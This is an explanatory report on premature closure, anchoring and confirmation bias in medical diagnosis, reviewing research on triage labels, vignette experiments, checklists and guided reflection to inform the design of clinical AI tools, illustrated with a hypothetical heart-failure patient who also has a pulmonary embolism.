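# Designing clinical AI to counter premature diagnostic closure

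## Premature closure, and what it means to force a second look

Premature closure is an error in which a clinician accepts a diagnosis and stops considering alternatives before the evidence justifies it. Researchers have long ranked it among the most common causes of diagnostic error. Hospitals have tried to counter it with training, checklists and planned pauses, and some researchers now hope that artificial intelligence (AI) can help, especially large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can read a case description and reply in prose. An LLM can suggest a diagnosis that the doctor has overlooked, but it can also suggest a wrong one early on and give the doctor a reason to stop looking.

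The example from here on is a hypothetical 74-year-old woman who has had heart failure for years and comes to an emergency department short of breath. Heart failure causes breathlessness because a weak heart lets fluid back up into the lungs. The triage nurse writes "heart failure, short of breath". The doctor sees swollen ankles, gives her oxygen and a diuretic (a drug that makes the kidneys shed fluid) and admits her to a ward. But she also has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung, which a diuretic doesn't treat. By evening her record contains two findings that don't fit heart failure well: one calf is more swollen than the other, and her chest X-ray shows less fluid than her breathlessness would suggest.

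The doctor's first thought was reasonable. In *Evidence for anchoring bias during physician decision-making* (2023), Ly, Shekelle and Song studied how emergency physicians handle real patients in this position, and the next section discusses their findings. In the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*, Mull and colleagues review a real case with a bad outcome and list factors that raise the risk of error. Two of them are present in this patient's case: an existing condition that makes the diagnosis less clear, and treatment that starts before the diagnosis is firm.

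### Anchoring, confirmation bias and closure

Anchoring means giving too much weight to an early piece of information and adjusting too little when later evidence arrives. The woman's history is real evidence for heart failure. The nurse's note only repeats that history, so a doctor who becomes more confident after reading it has counted the same evidence twice. A doctor who starts out 95% sure of heart failure and drops only to 85% after seeing the calf and the X-ray has adjusted too little if the findings justify something closer to 50%.

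Confirmation bias is seeking or reading evidence so that it supports the diagnosis already held. *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence*, a teaching primer from UCSF CODEX at the University of California, San Francisco, notes that this bias can influence which tests a doctor orders. Here the doctor might order a blood test for a hormone that a strained heart releases, and the level comes back high. In someone with long-standing heart failure it is often high on an ordinary day, and a large clot in the lung can raise it too. The result therefore does little to distinguish the two conditions, but the doctor takes it as proof of heart failure.

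In premature closure, doctors stop looking for other diagnoses. Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, quotes the maxim "When the diagnosis is made, the thinking stops." For example, a doctor enters "acute heart failure" in the record and moves on to the next patient, the night team continues the diuretic, and nobody orders a scan.

The three often travel together, but they can come apart. A doctor may anchor badly on heart failure and still order the scan out of habit. Another may weigh every finding fairly, conclude that heart failure is 80% likely, be right about the 80%, and stop there. The second doctor has shown no bias in judging the evidence, and the clot goes untreated all the same. (Whether closure is itself a bias is in dispute: Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, regard it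 as a consequence of confidence in an early, biased idea.)

*A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* (Croskerry and Campbell, 2021) provides some evidence about the order in which these biases appear. Croskerry and Campbell took 30 misdiagnoses from two emergency departments and reconstructed each one with the physician involved. They wanted real cases because most research on bias in medicine (77% of 213 studies, in a review they cite) uses vignettes, written patient cases that test diagnosis outside live care. They typically found five or six biases per case and numbered them in order of appearance. Anchoring appeared in 16 cases, at an average position of 1.69. Premature closure appeared in 10, at 3.89, and confirmation bias in 10, at 5.10. Confirmation bias tended to appear late, which would make sense if results keep arriving after the doctor has decided and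 the doctor interprets them as supporting that decision. I would not rely heavily on these numbers, because the reviewers taught this subject and knew how each case had ended, they call every bias they identified only "probable", and each average comes from a different subset of cases.

The distinction between anchoring and premature closure matters to tool designers because the remedies differ. A tool can address anchoring by hiding the triage note until the doctor has examined the patient, but to address closure it might send a message six hours later, when the X-ray is back.

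### When stopping is a mistake

Every diagnostic workup has to stop somewhere, because no affordable set of tests rules out everything and tests themselves do harm. Newman-Toker lists radiation from CT scans, kidney damage from the contrast dye, and the further procedures that follow when a scan shows something harmless that looks alarming. A doctor who never settled on a diagnosis would also injure patients, and would have time to see very few.

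Closure is an error only when it comes too early for the evidence and the stakes. Suppose that 5 in 100 patients like this woman have a clot. Heart failure is by far the most likely diagnosis, and if the remaining possibility were a strained chest muscle, the doctor could reasonably stop. But a clot can kill and is treatable, so a 5% chance may well be enough to justify a test. Besides the likelihood of the leading diagnosis, the doctor has to consider how likely the most dangerous alternative is, how much harm missing it would do, and the downsides of testing for it.

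Heart failure may also be a correct but incomplete diagnosis for this woman. Stopping the search after finding one condition is a recognized way to miss a second. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) makes this point when introducing a test of AI models on patients with several conditions at once.

A diagnosis that was reasonable to accept at first can also need reopening later. Newman-Toker gives the example of a 44-year-old man with headaches and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, a biopsy showed vasculitis (inflamed blood vessels), and his doctors started steroids and a second drug that suppresses the immune system. Newman-Toker considers both the working diagnosis and the treatment reasonable at that point. The man felt better, but over the following months scan after scan showed the masses growing. The doctors kept the diagnosis of vasculitis, which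 they had gradually come to record as certain rather than provisional. Four months after he first came in, he returned unable to speak or understand properly, and a second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer.

His improvement had misled them. Steroids also relieve swelling around a brain tumor, so feeling better on them was poor evidence for vasculitis. The woman with heart failure presents the same problem. Oxygen may ease her breathing whichever condition is responsible, so a doctor who sees her more comfortable at noon has learned little about the cause.

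### How often it happens

In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, the standard reference, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) studied 100 known errors involving internists. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, quality reviews and voluntary reports. They reviewed the records and interviewed the doctors where they could. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. Seven of the 100 errors were nobody's fault. In the other 93, they found 548 contributing factors, about six per case. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of cases and system factors, such as inefficient processes and poor communication, to 65%. Premature closure was the most common cause.

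Faulty or inadequate knowledge, by contrast, was uncommon. This is the main reason to think a prompt could help, since a doctor who already knows what a pulmonary embolism looks like may only need a reminder to consider it.

The method has two weaknesses. First, the reviewers knew that each diagnosis had turned out wrong, which makes the missed clue look more obvious than it was. Second, the collection contains only errors and leaves out cases where doctors stopped at the same point and were right. The study therefore shows that closure is common among errors, but not how often closing early leads to one.

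Estimating how often diagnosis goes wrong requires a sample of patients who weren't selected for having had an error. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, reviewed the records of 347 adults, in random order, from the internal medicine wards of five Swiss hospitals. They found at least one diagnostic error in 52 patients, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 19.1%), and 43 of the 52 came to some harm. In 40 of the 52, doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis or had considered it late. In 26, they had given too much weight to a competing or coexisting diagnosis. Both categories overlap heavily with premature closure, though neither matches it exactly.

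One of the Swiss cases is close to the running example. Doctors had paused a patient's blood thinner before a bowel procedure. Three days later the patient had low oxygen and sharp chest pain when breathing in. The team suspected pneumonia, saw nothing on the X-ray and chose to observe. Later that day the patient fainted, and a CT scan showed clots in both lungs. In another case, doctors made the opposite mistake. They attributed a patient's overnight deterioration to a suspected pulmonary embolism, but the cause was necrotizing fasciitis, a fast-spreading soft-tissue infection. A tool that suggested pulmonary embolism for every sick patient would have helped in the first case but reinforced the mistake in the second.

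The 15% figure is uncertain. Working separately, the two reviewers agreed on an error in only 18 patients, and they identified most of the others in discussion after they had disagreed. The figure also depends on how error is defined. *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients* (Dalal, Plombon and colleagues, 2025) counted only harmful errors and estimated that they affected 7.2% of general medicine inpatients at one Boston hospital; the comparable Swiss figure is 43 of 347, about 12%. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* (Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues, 2026) followed 515 emergency patients prospectively, which avoids some of the problems with old records, and found a discrepancy between the emergency and final diagnoses in 10.1%. It does not call these errors, because a diagnosis can change even if no one made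 a mistake in reaching the first one. The inpatient error estimates range from about one in fourteen to one in seven, depending on what is counted, and premature closure accounts for an unknown share of those errors.

### Forcing functions and advice

A forcing function is a design feature that prevents a person from continuing until they have taken a required step. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a course for health workers, gives the example of the Audi accidents of the 1980s, in which cars lurched forward or backward as drivers shifted out of park. Drivers must now press the brake before the car will shift. Hospitals use forcing functions too, such as the pharmacy computer that will not fill an order until someone has entered the patient's allergies, weight and height. The National Center for Patient Safety ranks safety measures in three tiers and,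 according to American Nurse, puts forcing functions in the strongest, among the measures that eliminate the chance of an error.

Most decision support (software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice, warnings or questions) is far weaker than this. A message that reads "Consider pulmonary embolism", with a button to dismiss it, is advice the doctor can ignore. It would become a forcing function if the hospital's software blocked the woman's admission until her doctor had entered one alternative diagnosis and a reason for rejecting it. Newman-Toker suggests a milder version, a required field in the electronic record where the doctor grades each diagnosis by certainty, from "speculative" to "confirmed". A diagnostic time-out, a planned pause in which the clinician reconsiders the working diagnosis, is advice if a poster recommends it and a forcing function if the admission cannot go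 ahead without it.

The car analogy fails in an important way, because pressing the brake is itself the safe act, and a car can require it. A doctor's reconsideration is mental, so software can check only for outward signs of it. A doctor in a hurry can satisfy the requirement by typing "embolism, unlikely" without reconsidering the diagnosis.

Compulsion also has drawbacks. Lockton, writing on design, notes that drivers have historically hated cars that would not start until they fastened the seatbelt. On a ward, compulsion can do worse than irritate people. A patient whose lungs really are filling with fluid needs the diuretic now, and a mandatory form can cause harm by delaying it.

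### Four design choices

Anyone building an AI tool for the woman with heart failure has to decide whether the clinician or the AI gives an opinion first, what the AI shows, how independent it is, and when it interrupts.

In a clinician-first workflow, the doctor records an assessment before seeing the AI's, while an AI-first workflow shows the AI's assessment first. Seeing the AI's assessment first might help the doctor look past the triage note and catch the woman's clot, if the AI ranks a clot near the top. If the AI instead suggests "acute heart failure", both the note and the AI anchor the doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The doctor may also show automation bias, which is following a machine's advice when one's own evidence or judgment should have prevailed.

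The content of the advice is separate from its order. The screen could show a single diagnosis or a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain her findings. It could also show a question, such as why only one calf is swollen, or the case against heart failure, whether or not the software rates heart failure as likely.

Independence is easier to overlook. If the doctor types "74-year-old with worsening heart failure" and asks an LLM for its view, the model has received the doctor's conclusion along with the facts. Suppose the doctor and the AI are each wrong 15% of the time. If their errors were fully independent, both would be wrong in about 2 cases in 100 (0.15 × 0.15). If the AI always repeated the doctor's conclusion, both would be wrong in 15. Those shared errors are the dangerous ones because they can lead to false confirmation, in which the AI agrees with a wrong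 diagnosis and the doctor becomes more confident in it.

The tool could interrupt at triage, when the doctor orders the diuretic, or in the evening, once the calf and X-ray findings are on record. The best time depends largely on the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. If 5 in 100 breathless patients with heart failure have a clot and the software warns of a clot in all 100, only 5% of its alerts are correct. Clinicians who see many unhelpful alerts pay less attention to the next one, which is known as alert fatigue. Waiting for findings that don't fit heart failure should raise the share of correct alerts, but it would delay them by hours and miss some clots that never produce such findings. The doctor's own unease might also serve as a trigger. In the study by Ackfeld and colleagues, each extra point of difficulty that physicians reported, on a five-point scale,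 was associated with 42% higher odds of a discrepancy. But the case of the woman with heart failure feels easy, so her doctor's unease would be unlikely to trigger an alert.

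## How an early label narrows the diagnostic search

In emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a triage nurse enters a short "Patient Visit Reason" before a doctor sees the patient. For someone with heart failure who is struggling to breathe, the nurse might type "SOB", for shortness of breath, or "SOB/CHF", which adds congestive heart failure. In both cases, the patient's medical record already lists heart failure. Ly and colleagues used this difference in wording to test whether naming a diagnosis early changes what doctors look for.

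### The triage note

The researchers analyzed 108,019 visits to 104 VA facilities between 2011 and 2018 by patients with known heart failure who came in short of breath. They excluded anyone who had filled a prescription for a blood thinner in the previous 30 days, since that person might already be in treatment for a clot. The nurse's entry mentioned heart failure in 4,392 of the visits (4.1%). The researchers then looked for any of four tests that a doctor might order if they suspected a pulmonary embolism: a blood test called D-dimer, a CT scan of the chest with contrast dye, a scan that compares airflow and blood flow in the lungs, and an ultrasound of the legs.

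Ly and colleagues found that doctors tested for blood clots in 8.8% of patients whose entry mentioned heart failure, compared with 13.4% of other patients. When they did test, they took 90.4 minutes from arrival for the heart failure group, compared with 74.9 minutes for the others. They also ordered a hormone test for heart strain more often for the heart failure group, in 78.0% of visits compared with 71.1%. The researchers adjusted all these figures for age, other illnesses and several risk factors for clots. They also compared patients of the same doctor, so the gap can't come from some doctors being quicker to test than others.

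Testing less would be sensible if patients the nurse had labeled "CHF" were less likely to have a clot. To check, the researchers counted every pulmonary embolism that doctors diagnosed within 30 days of the visit. The rates were 1.2% with the label and 1.1% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. During the emergency visit, though, doctors found clots in only 0.08% of the labeled patients, compared with 0.23% of the others. Ly and colleagues infer that clots were about equally common in both groups and that doctors who had read "CHF" tended to find them later, which is consistent with anchoring on heart failure.

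The inference depends on the two groups having the same risk, and the data leave some room for doubt. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in 30-day diagnoses runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher, so the labeled patients may have had anywhere from about a fifth fewer clots to a third more. The calculation also assumes that a clot found in the third week was present on the first day, but some patients may have developed one later, for instance while lying in a hospital bed.

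The groups also differed from the start. The labeled patients had been admitted for heart failure more often in the previous year (0.9 times on average, against 0.5). Fewer of them had a fast heart rate (13.7% against 21.2%) or low oxygen (7.1% against 12.7%), both of which might make a doctor suspect a clot. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the results, and a smaller matched sample gave similar ones. But Ly and colleagues concede that their records lacked other things a doctor would notice, such as coughed-up blood, signs of a clot in the leg, or swelling in both legs. A nurse may also have written "CHF" because she knew the patient often came in with worsening heart failure.

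They also raise the possibility that the doctor is reacting to the patient and not to the screen, since a patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" will probably tell the doctor the same thing. If so, a tool that hid the nurse's entry would achieve little.

Wilson, a Yale physician who comments on new medical studies, used the raw counts to estimate how many clots the emergency doctors missed. If every clot found within 30 days was already there at the visit, they missed 41 of 43 in the labeled patients (95%) and 850 of 1,081 in the others (79%). The second figure is arguably more worrying, because those doctors had no label in the visit reason to mislead them. If doctors had caught clots in the labeled patients at the same rate as in the others, they would have found about nine during the emergency visit instead of two, a difference of seven patients in eight years, out of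 nearly 900 missed clots. Ly and colleagues say that anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes, and they don't know whether the delays harmed anyone.

The records also don't show what the doctors were thinking. As Wilson notes, a doctor who ordered no test may never have thought of a clot, or may have thought of it and judged it unlikely. The test results count slightly against the anchoring account. If the label made doctors slower to suspect a clot, the patients they still tested should have had stronger signs of one, and a larger share of tests should have found a clot. Instead, the share was smaller, with clots in 2 of the 360 tested patients who had the label and 231 of the 13,886 who did not. Two clots are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the pattern would also fit if the labelled patients really had a lower risk that day.

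Aberegg and Graham criticized the use of the word "anchoring" in a letter to the journal. In their reply, *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) agreed that earlier research had mostly used numbers as anchors and that controlled experiments with diagnoses would be useful.

### A misleading finding, early or late

Al Essa and colleagues tested a closely related question in a controlled experiment. They gave 12 vignettes to 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates. One described a 45-year-old lawyer with upper abdominal pain and a long history of heavy drinking. He had spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest, a liver with an irregular surface and shrunken testicles. The correct diagnosis was cirrhosis, but he had also had prostate cancer surgery five years earlier, which could lead students to conclude wrongly that the cancer had come back.

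The researchers wrote three versions of each case, with the misleading finding placed at the beginning, placed at the end, or left out. Each student diagnosed four cases in each version and never saw the same case twice. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded how long the student spent on each.

| Misleading finding | Average accuracy | Errors that matched the misleading finding | Reading time per word |
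|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 13% | 0.490 seconds |
| At the end | 17% | 30% | 0.463 seconds |
| At the beginning | 11% | 33% | 0.436 seconds |

(Accuracy is an average score that gives half credit for partly correct answers.)

The misleading findings clearly hurt the students' performance, but it is less clear that their position mattered, because neither the difference in accuracy (11% versus 17%) nor the difference in errors (33% versus 30%) was statistically significant. The evidence for premature closure is therefore mainly reading time. Al Essa and colleagues reasoned that students would read more slowly while undecided between two diagnoses and faster once they had settled on one. When the misleading finding came at the beginning, students spent 11% less time per word than when there was no misleading finding. The largest drop, 16%, was on the physical examination screen, just after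 the history. When the finding came at the end, reading time did not differ significantly from the version without it.

Students may have read faster because they had made up their minds, or because they were skimming the later screens for anything that fit their first idea, which is confirmation bias. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They asked for a diagnosis only at the end of each case, so nobody knows what the students believed after the first screen or whether they had stopped considering alternatives by then.

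The instructions may also have contributed. The researchers told students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, adding that "the first impression is often correct". Every student read this before every type of case, so it can't explain the differences by itself. But it could have enlarged them, because students may have had a first impression to trust only when the first screen contained a vivid clue. Al Essa and colleagues list the instruction as a limitation and want the experiment repeated with less time pressure.

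It's also unclear how well the timing result carries over to doctors. The students were about 20 years old, had not started clinical training, and scored only 27% on the cases with nothing misleading in them. *Context and clinical reasoning* also found anchoring among medical students, some of whom held on to a diagnosis of strep throat when a new skin lesion should have made them suspect HIV. Earlier work by the same team with residents (doctors in specialty training) and experts had not identified anchoring. In another experiment, 68 Dutch residents took longer and felt less confident when they diagnosed cases with misleading early findings. At least some doctors seem to notice that such a case is difficult, even if they get it wrong.

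### What a calculation would do with the same evidence

Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the student experiment, questions whether the students were biased at all. The experimenters treat the old prostate cancer as a distraction, but to the student it's one more fact about the patient, and a history of cancer does make a return of cancer more likely. A program that only applied the rules of probability would also shift toward the wrong diagnosis when given that fact. Norman reports confirming this by having an AI model work through the cirrhosis case. Such a program would give the same answer whether the fact came first or last, whereas the students' answers differed, but Norman regards that difference as small.

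Such a program would apply Bayes' theorem, which the woman with heart failure can illustrate. The first section supposed that 5 in 100 patients like her have a clot. Doctors eventually diagnosed a clot in about 1.1% of the VA patients, though the true share may be higher because they tested so few. A probability of 1.1% means odds of about 1 to 90, or one patient with a clot for every 90 without.

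A doctor updates the odds by multiplying them by the finding's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the finding is in people with the condition than in people without it. If one calf being clearly more swollen than the other has a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds rise from 1:90 to 10:90, and the probability rises from 1.1% to 10%. Most doctors would then want a test, though they might reasonably have decided against one at 1.1%.

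The order of the evidence doesn't matter, because multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order. The nurse's label, "heart failure", only repeats the history, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

But the probability rises to 10% only if someone compares both calves and knows what the difference means. A doctor who has settled on heart failure may never examine the legs, so that doctor's estimate of the chance of a clot stays at 1.1%. Another doctor sees the larger calf but attributes it to heart failure, which makes legs swell. Heart failure usually swells both legs, so this doctor has given a likelihood ratio of 1 to a finding that should have a ratio of 10, and the estimate again stays at 1.1%. The first doctor stopped searching too soon, while the second didn't know what the finding meant. The two cases look the same in the hospital's records because neither doctor ordered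 a scan.

Norman's argument explains why a misleading finding should lower accuracy somewhat even in a perfect reasoner, but it explains less about why the effect on the students was so large. When the finding came first, they gave the diagnosis it suggested about three times as often as the right one. Students aged 20 don't know all the likelihood ratios that are built into the imaginary program. Someone who knew how strongly spider-shaped blood vessels and shrunken testicles point to cirrhosis would probably still have put cirrhosis first.

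Doctors depart from Bayesian calculation even when they have studied it. In *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015) gave four vignettes to 55 residents who had been taught Bayesian reasoning. Some versions included extra features that are typical of a disease but don't help distinguish it from the alternatives, so a calculation would ignore them. With these features added, the residents' odds of diagnosing the disease rose by a factor of 2.83. The residents may have reasoned badly, by matching the patient to a mental picture of the disease, or they may not have known that the added features were useless.

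### Biased reasoning or missing knowledge

Researchers have argued for years over whether cognitive bias or lack of knowledge causes more diagnostic errors. *Clarifying the muddle*, a taxonomy of cognitive biases in medicine, cites many position papers and expert guidelines that present bias as one of the primary causes of medical error. Croskerry, whose reconstructions of 30 misdiagnoses appeared in the first section, is a leading proponent of this view. Norman, Mamede, Schmidt and several colleagues argue instead that doctors go wrong mostly because they don't know, or can't recall, the findings that distinguish similar-looking diseases. Schmidt and Mamede also helped run the student experiment, and their paper on premature closure ends by attributing people's susceptibility to bias to a lack of knowledge.

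Those who attribute diagnostic errors to bias can cite doctors who knew enough and still fixed on one idea. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017) reviewed videos of 70 sessions in which 25 first-year doctors treated a computerized mannequin, with actors playing the rest of the team. In one scenario a patient became breathless after knee surgery, and in another a patient was unconscious from an overdose of a narcotic painkiller. Two reviewers judged that anchoring occurred in 75.7% of the sessions and premature closure in 78.6%. Sessions with anchoring took longer to reach a diagnosis. When a senior colleague questioned the doctors at the end, all of them showed that they knew how these conditions present.

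Those percentages are hard to interpret because the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57 of the 70 sessions. The reviewers identified premature closure in 55, so at least 42 sessions had both premature closure and a correct diagnosis. Either the doctors were often lucky or the reviewers used a loose standard for calling closure premature. Also, a doctor who can describe a narcotic overdose when a senior colleague asks may still not know which finding would rule out the other causes of unconsciousness.

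Much of the remaining evidence for bias comes from people looking back at errors, and their judgments are unreliable. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to read eight accounts of a doctor's diagnostic workup and pick out the biases from a list. Half the accounts ended by implying that the doctor had been right, and half that the doctor had been wrong. The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. They also hardly agreed on which biases were present.

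The result supports the earlier doubts about the error reviews by Croskerry and Campbell and by Graber and colleagues, but it doesn't show that the biases were absent. It also doesn't automatically favor the view that the doctors lacked knowledge, because a reviewer who knows the right answer can just as easily decide afterward that the doctor must not have known it.

People who review their own errors tend to report both biases and gaps in knowledge. In *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, 24 residents each presented a case that had gone badly and identified an average of 3.7 biases in it. Anchoring was the most common, in 12 cases. Eleven of the 24 also named gaps in their knowledge. The course was meant to teach them to recognize biases, so they probably looked harder for biases than for knowledge gaps.

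The best evidence for the role of knowledge comes from an experiment in which researchers changed what doctors knew and then tried to mislead them. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) studied 91 second-year residents at eight teaching hospitals in Brazil. They tested for availability bias, which is judging a diagnosis more likely because an example comes easily to mind. This differs from anchoring, but both can give a doctor a wrong first idea.

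In the two-hour first phase, the residents practiced on diseases that cause either chronic diarrhea or jaundice. For each case, they listed which findings supported each possible diagnosis, which contradicted it and which were missing. They then identified the findings that distinguished one disease from another and compared their tables with tables four experts had completed. A week later, they read a case of inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis, which the researchers presented as part of an unrelated study. Then they diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled the disease they had just read about, but all six had a different cause.

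On the cases that resembled the recent one, residents who had practiced on that group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1, compared with 0.24 for residents who had practiced on the other group. On the other three cases, where the recent example could not mislead them, the two sets of residents scored about the same (0.36 and 0.41).

In a second experiment, reported in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, 62 Dutch residents first read cases meant to mislead them and then diagnosed others that looked similar. Afterward, they took a rapid test of which findings belong to which disease. Those who knew the distinguishing findings better had given an average of 0.35 biased diagnoses out of a possible four, compared with 0.97 for those who knew them less well. The researchers did not assign levels of knowledge, so the better-informed residents may have differed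 in other ways, but the result agrees with the Brazilian one.

These experiments suggest that both bias and lack of knowledge contribute to misdiagnosis. The recent case misled residents, but knowing the distinguishing findings largely protected them. A review article, *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, takes a similar middle position and adds workload, interruptions and unusual symptoms to the list of causes. How much each cause contributes on an ordinary ward is still unclear, because the Brazilian researchers chose difficult cases and a biasing method already known to work. Even the residents who had practiced got fewer than half of the answers right.

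### Which bias is it?

Researchers who accept that bias is at work may still be trying to correct the wrong one. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, discuss a Spanish experiment in which physicians were more likely to settle on a serious diagnosis if the patient had suggested it. The experimenters called this anchoring. Martínez and Martínez object that in the original psychological research, even a meaningless number could act as an anchor and pull people's estimates toward it. A suggested diagnosis, by contrast, gives the physician a hypothesis, and the physician may then look for evidence in its favor, which is confirmation bias. The experimenters never asked the physicians what they suspected before the patient spoke, so the results can't distinguish the two biases.

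Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment to test for confirmation bias. Some doctors would read a cue with no medical meaning, such as "you are the 47th patient today", and others would read a suggested diagnosis. Half of each group would write down their own ideas before the cue and half after it. The researchers would also record which tests the doctors ordered. If doctors mostly ordered tests that could support the suggested diagnosis and neglected those that could rule out alternatives, Martínez and Martínez would count that as direct evidence of confirmation bias.

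By that standard, the VA doctors' test ordering looks at least partly like confirmation bias. When the nurse mentioned heart failure, they ordered the test that could support heart failure more often and the tests that could reveal a clot less often. The student experiment has the same gap as the Spanish one, since the students never recorded a first impression.

The distinction between anchoring and confirmation bias affects what a tool should do. Martínez and Martínez suggest countering anchoring by having the doctor consider several diagnoses at the outset. For confirmation bias, they recommend deliberately looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis, which takes more effort. For the woman with heart failure, the first remedy might mean listing three causes of breathlessness when she arrives, and the second might mean asking in the evening which of her findings heart failure doesn't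 explain.

### Prompts to reflect or specific knowledge

If biased reasoning is the main problem, a tool should change how doctors diagnose. Ly and colleagues suggest showing doctors the patient's symptoms at first instead of a specific diagnosis. The nurse's entry would then read "short of breath", and the heart failure would remain in the history for the doctor to find. This might lose some useful information, for example when the nurse knows the patient well. Wilson suggests that doctors ask "What else could this be?" about every new case. Software could display that question without any medical knowledge, so it could never suggest a wrong diagnosis. But the second doctor in the Bayesian example, who misread the swollen calf, could answer "nothing else" in good faith.

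If missing knowledge is the main problem, the tool has to supply facts. It might display a reminder that heart failure usually swells both legs and prompt the doctor to check whether one calf is larger than the other. This would help both doctors who never looked and those who looked but didn't know what the difference meant, so it seems the safer choice while the dispute is unsettled. Ly and colleagues also mention teaching doctors the findings that distinguish alternative diagnoses. But someone, or some software, must choose the right alternative to ask about. A question about calves would not have helped the Swiss patient with necrotizing fasciitis, whose doctors wrongly suspected a pulmonary embolism.

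The experiments on knowledge also don't test such a tool. Mamede and colleagues taught residents a week in advance and state that they were not studying help given at the moment of diagnosis. Trials of checklists come closer to testing that kind of help. The residents also worked out the distinguishing findings before they saw the experts' answers, a step that a message on a screen would skip. A tool could keep that step by asking the doctor which finding would separate heart failure from a clot before showing the answer, but this would take more time with every patient.

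## What checklists, time-outs and guided reflection have achieved

Researchers have tested question cards, worksheets and short pauses on the ward as ways to help doctors reconsider a diagnosis without AI. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) sorts diagnostic checklists into two types. Process-focused checklists are mainly meant to counter biased reasoning, and contain general prompts, such as "What else could this be?", that are the same for every patient. Content-specific checklists are mainly meant to fill gaps in knowledge, and name diagnoses or findings to consider for a given complaint or test.

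### General prompts

*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested four prompts whose initials spell SLOW. The doctor considers whether they are sure and why, looks for what is lacking in the data, imagines that the opposite is true, and thinks of the worst-case scenario. The researchers recruited doctors and medical students online and gave them ten short cases, each written to trigger a particular bias. A random half used the tool as a forcing function, in which they had to complete an onscreen checklist based on the prompts after each case before the software would let them continue.

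The SLOW group solved 2.8 of ten cases on average and the control group 3.1, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tool didn't clearly slow people down either, since the extra 11 seconds or so its users spent on each case could also be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people simply clicked through the prompts, as a hurried doctor might with a mandatory form.

The trial had serious problems. About three-quarters of the 300 recruits quit early or gave unusable answers, which left fewer than half of the 168 participants the researchers had planned for. Some cases were too hard to reveal a benefit; only one person solved the third case, for example. Even so, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases with the tool to 0.45 more, so a gain of even one case in ten looks unlikely.

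Users liked SLOW, though. In separate interviews, 20 students and doctors at an Edinburgh hospital talked through the cases, most of them using the tool. O'Sullivan and Schofield judged that it often helped people reframe a case, and that considering the opposite led to safer plans even when the diagnosis didn't improve. A hospital that only surveyed its doctors would probably have concluded that SLOW worked.

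Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, compared the two types of checklist. The researchers gave 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity, to 40 first-year residents and 21 cardiology fellows (doctors training as heart specialists). Each trainee typed an interpretation, then checked it on a new screen. One group used a checklist of biases such as anchoring, another used a checklist of features to examine (rate, rhythm and so on), and a control group had only a general instruction to look for errors.

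Half of the ECGs contained a trap, either a history that suggested a wrong diagnosis or a second abnormality that a reader might miss after finding one. The traps increased trainees' errors, from an average of 0.67 on ECGs without a trap to 1.08 on those with a misleading history and 1.82 on those with a second abnormality (partly because a tracing with two abnormalities has more to miss). Neither checklist significantly reduced errors, even on the ECGs with traps, although the group with the bias checklist had just had a lesson on those biases.

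The trainees revised only 97 of 1,220 interpretations (8%) on the second look. Those 97 contained an average of 1.87 errors before revision and 1.86 after, so the revisions added about as many errors as they removed.

### Guided reflection

Guided reflection takes more work than answering a few prompts. Mamede, who led the Brazilian experiment on knowledge, has studied it for years with Schmidt and others. The doctor writes down the first diagnosis that comes to mind, rereads the case, and lists the findings that support and contradict it. The doctor then names alternative diagnoses, lists the evidence for and against each, ranks all the diagnoses and gives a final answer. For the woman with heart failure, the doctor would list the swollen ankles as evidence for that diagnosis, and the larger calf and fairly clear X-ray as evidence against it. The doctor would also consider pulmonary embolism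 and list the larger calf as evidence for it.

Guided reflection has the best record of the general approaches. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) report in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* that their earlier review found it the most consistently successful method, with benefits in five studies. In one of those, by Mamede and colleagues, it improved the final diagnosis only in complex cases. A meta-analysis of research published between 2000 and 2016 found an average gain from guided reflection of 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52), enough to move a doctor from the middle of the group to about the 65th percentile.

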